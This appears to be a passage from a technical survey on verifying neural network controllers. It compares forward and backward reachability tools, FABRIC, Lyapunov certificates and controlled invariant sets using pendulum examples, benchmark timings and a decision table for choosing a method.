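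Siefert and colleagues compared their hybrid zonotopes with CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR on a pendulum with two initial sets. For the narrow set, with angles from 1 to 1.2, every tool succeeded. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR each took less than a second, hybrid zonotopes took 312 seconds and NNV took 2086 seconds. For the wider set, with angles from 0 to 1, only hybrid zonotopes produced a usable result without splitting the set (see the section on segment counts). Siefert and colleagues kept the other tools' settings from the narrow set and could not find better ones, although the tools' developers might have found some.

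These four tools were the entrants in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP in 2022 and 2023. ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Most of the benchmarks in this literature come from it, but the papers change them. The OvertPoly version of the pendulum takes steps of 0.05 time units instead of OVERT's 0.1, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 in the second half of the run. Siefert and colleagues dropped the safety property and computed only reachable sets. Computation times from different papers are not comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name.

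### Working backwards from the unsafe region

Forward analysis can fail to prove that a safe system is safe when it encloses the reachable states in convex sets. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. Any convex set that contains both groups of trajectories also contains the obstacle. Backward analysis computes the states that lead into the obstacle, and the robot is safe if none of them lies in the initial set.

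A network is difficult to run backwards because a ReLU output of 0 can come from any input that is zero or negative, and a layer's weight matrix may have no inverse. The paper's program for nonlinear plants avoids inversion by keeping the forward equations and OVERT's enclosure, requiring the next state to lie in the target set, and minimising and maximising each variable of the current state.

The one-step program for the one-unit controller needs only small changes to do this. Suppose a next velocity of 0.36 or more is unsafe. The forward program finds that the next velocity can reach 0.369, so some starts may be unsafe. For the backward program, we add the constraint

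velocity + 0.2s + 0.8u ≥ 0.36

and minimise and maximise the starting angle and velocity. The result is a box with angles from 1 to 1.013 and velocities from 0.1898 to 0.2. Every unsafe start lies in this corner, which makes up about 0.3% of the initial box, and all other starts are safe for that step. A designer could exclude the corner from the operating conditions or retrain the controller there.

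In this example, the initial box provides the domain for the sine's enclosure. In general, a backward query needs a domain before the relevant earlier states are known. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* first leaves out the network and finds all states from which some permitted control input could reach the target. This set then serves as the domain for the full program.

In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues start from the whole operating region and shrink the domain by repeating the query (see the section on unrolling). On the unicycle, the older method took 79 to 92 minutes for five backward steps. Their method took one to two minutes without any shrinking, and its sets had about a twelfth of the volume. On TORA, the older method was faster and slightly tighter. On the harder benchmarks, the older method often reached the 900-second limit on each solver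 call, which loosened its sets and lengthened its run times.

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) represents the backward reachable set as a hybrid zonotope instead of a box, so the set can consist of several separate pieces. A closed-form expression gives the set at each step, but checking whether it intersects the initial states still requires a MILP.

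The method has been tried with two enclosures, OVERT's and a chain of segments through points on the curve, shifted up and down by a constant error bound. With ten breakpoints, both need nine binary variables. OVERT's needs 36 continuous variables instead of 22 and 20 equations instead of 14, but it is usually tighter because the gap between its upper and lower bounds narrows towards the breakpoints. The method also handles tanh and sigmoid controllers by enclosing their activation functions in the same way as the plant dynamics.

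### What FABRIC adds

FABRIC runs forward analysis from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward analysis from the target for the last steps, then compares the two sets where they meet. Neither analysis covers the full horizon, so both accumulate less error.

For a safety property, the forward sets must avoid the unsafe region, and the last forward set must also not intersect any backward set. The backward sets can be over-approximations, because the proof still holds if they include some harmless states along with all the dangerous ones.

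To prove a goal-reaching property, the last forward set must lie inside a backward set of states that all reach the goal. This backward set may leave out some states that reach the goal, but it must not include any that don't. To find one, Akinwande and colleagues choose a candidate box and run a forward query from it. If the overapproximated forward set lies inside the goal, every state in the box reaches the goal. Their best method for choosing boxes samples points, keeps those that reach the goal, and fits a large box inside the convex hull of the kept points. An earlier method, BURNS, found larger sets on TORA but no usable set on the unicycle or the aircraft.

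The table shows the times for the medium-sized controllers. One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 1158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 5823 s | 7350 s | 3459 s |

When both properties must be verified, FABRIC cuts the total time by more than half for the unicycle but nearly doubles it for the aircraft. Akinwande and colleagues used at least three quarters of the steps for forward analysis but did not determine the best way to divide the steps.

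### Proving one step for a whole region

Unlike a reachability proof, a Lyapunov function V can cover every time horizon at once. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. The solver has to check this decrease from every state in a region, but only for one step, so the enclosure's error does not accumulate.

The pendulum near upright, with the torque −angle − 0.5 velocity, has a simple Lyapunov function:

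V = 6 angle² + 4 angle × velocity + velocity²

If the sine equalled the angle, V would shrink to exactly 0.66 times its value in each step. Now enclose the sine between angle − 0.05 and angle + 0.05, which is valid for angles up to 0.67 in either direction. The error shifts the next velocity by at most 0.01, which increases √V by at most 0.01. In each step,

next √V ≤ 0.8124 √V + 0.01

V therefore decreases as long as it is above 0.0029. The enclosure is valid wherever V is below 0.89, so every trajectory that starts in that region eventually brings V to about 0.0029 or less. From then on, the angle stays within about 0.038 of upright.

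This also proves the overshoot limit for the small initial box with angles and velocities within 0.1 of zero. V is at most 0.11 there, so after one step the angle always stays within 0.198 of upright, inside the limit of 0.2167. With the same gap of 0.05, the one-step queries in the section on error growth gave an angle range of ±1.72 at step 25. That range is wider because the queries use boxes, which don't fit the spiralling motion as well as the tilted ellipses that form the level sets of V.

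For the original initial box, with angles from 1 to 1.2, the Lyapunov function V cannot prove the limit directly. V has the same value for a state and its mirror image, so any sublevel set of V that contains an angle of 1 also contains −1. A mixed proof could avoid this problem by using forward queries for the first steps, until V is below 0.093 everywhere in the reachable set, and then using V for all the remaining steps.

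Neural network controllers rarely come with such a convenient V, so researchers have recently trained one. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together. During training, they search for states where V fails to decrease and use them as new examples.

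Two of the designs for V are positive away from the target by construction, so the solver only has to check that V decreases. For each cell of the region, a program finds the maximum of V after the step minus V before it. If this maximum is negative in every cell, V decreases throughout the region. The program contains the controller once and V twice, once for the state before the step and once for the state after.

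Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a method related to CROWN to compute one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on the dynamics in each cell. The plant therefore adds no 0/1 variables, and smaller cells replace extra segments. If V is piecewise linear, each check is a MILP. Their other design, a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, has a squared output, so the check is a harder mixed-integer quadratic program, but they report advantages for this network on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

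A trajectory could leave a box-shaped region in the next step while V still decreases, so checking the region is not enough. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V just outside the region. A trajectory that starts inside with a lower value cannot leave, since V would have to rise. They then enlarge the region ring by ring without retraining.

Like the SMT-based check mentioned earlier, their check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, so it can show that the state comes close to the target and stays there, but not that it converges exactly. The pendulum example similarly leaves out the region where V is below 0.0029. A tighter enclosure shrinks this region. For angles within 0.1 radians of upright, the sine differs from the angle by less than 0.0002, and the excluded region shrinks to about 0.00015 radians.

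The main drawback of this method is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 cells per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 400 cells, and a system with six variables needs 64 million. Larger cells reduce the number but loosen the bounds. The method also depends on finding a suitable Lyapunov function V, and a failed search does not show that the system is unstable.

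### Finding the states that a controller could keep safe

Invariant sets are another form of one-step certificate. If every step from a set leads back into it, and the set contains no unsafe states, a system that starts there stays safe forever. A controlled invariant set only requires that some permitted input keeps the state inside, so it shows where a safe controller is possible but doesn't establish that a particular controller is safe.

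Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, compute such sets for plants modelled by known equations plus a neural network that corrects them. The network is part of the plant, not the controller. Their algorithm divides the state space into boxes and sorts them into those inside the largest invariant set, those outside it and those still undecided. Splitting boxes can settle more of the undecided ones.

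For each box, the algorithm must find one input that brings the whole box back into the set. It bounds the next state with functions that are linear in the input, so each side of the set becomes a threshold for the input. For example, if the box contains pendulum states with angles from 1 to 1.1 and velocities from 0 to 0.1, the torque must lie between about −0.335 and −0.223 to keep the next velocity between −0.1 and 0.1. These two thresholds divide the torque range into three intervals. Within each interval, either every torque works or none does, so testing one torque from each is enough.

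This check needs no MILP, works with activation functions other than ReLU, and can process many boxes in parallel. But its bounds replace the state with constants inside each box, so the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box. As with Lyapunov functions, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### A decision table

A proof from any sound tool is enough, so it makes sense to start with the fastest one. CORA or POLAR may finish in under a second on a narrow initial set, so a failed attempt takes little time. The suggestions below are rules of thumb based on a few benchmarks, most with two to six state variables.

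| Feature | Case | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| State dimension | Up to about six variables, with at most three in each update formula | Enclosures with a MILP solver |
| | Six or more variables multiplied together | Polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models, with enclosures only for short queries |
| Controller | ReLU network with few undecided units | Enclosures with a MILP solver |
| | ReLU network with many undecided units | Enclosures with bound propagation and splitting, as in CLIPPER |
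| | Tanh or sigmoid network | Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes |
| Horizon | Up to about 50 steps | Enclosures with a mixture of short and long queries |
| | Unlimited, with two to four state variables | A Lyapunov function or invariant set, after forward queries if necessary |
| Nonlinearity | Smooth functions on a narrow range | Polynomial zonotopes or Taylor models |
| | Smooth functions on a wide range | Enclosures, or hybrid zonotopes built from them |
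| | Switches and logic | Hybrid zonotopes or a MILP |
| Time | Safety between the steps matters | A continuous-time tool, or enclosures with error terms |
| Property | Loose limits on a few variables | CORA or POLAR |
| | Tight limits on many variables | Enclosures with long queries |
| | A small obstacle between groups of trajectories | Backward analysis |
| | Every start reaches a goal, and forward analysis is too slow | FABRIC |
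| | Whether any controller could keep the system safe | A controlled invariant set |
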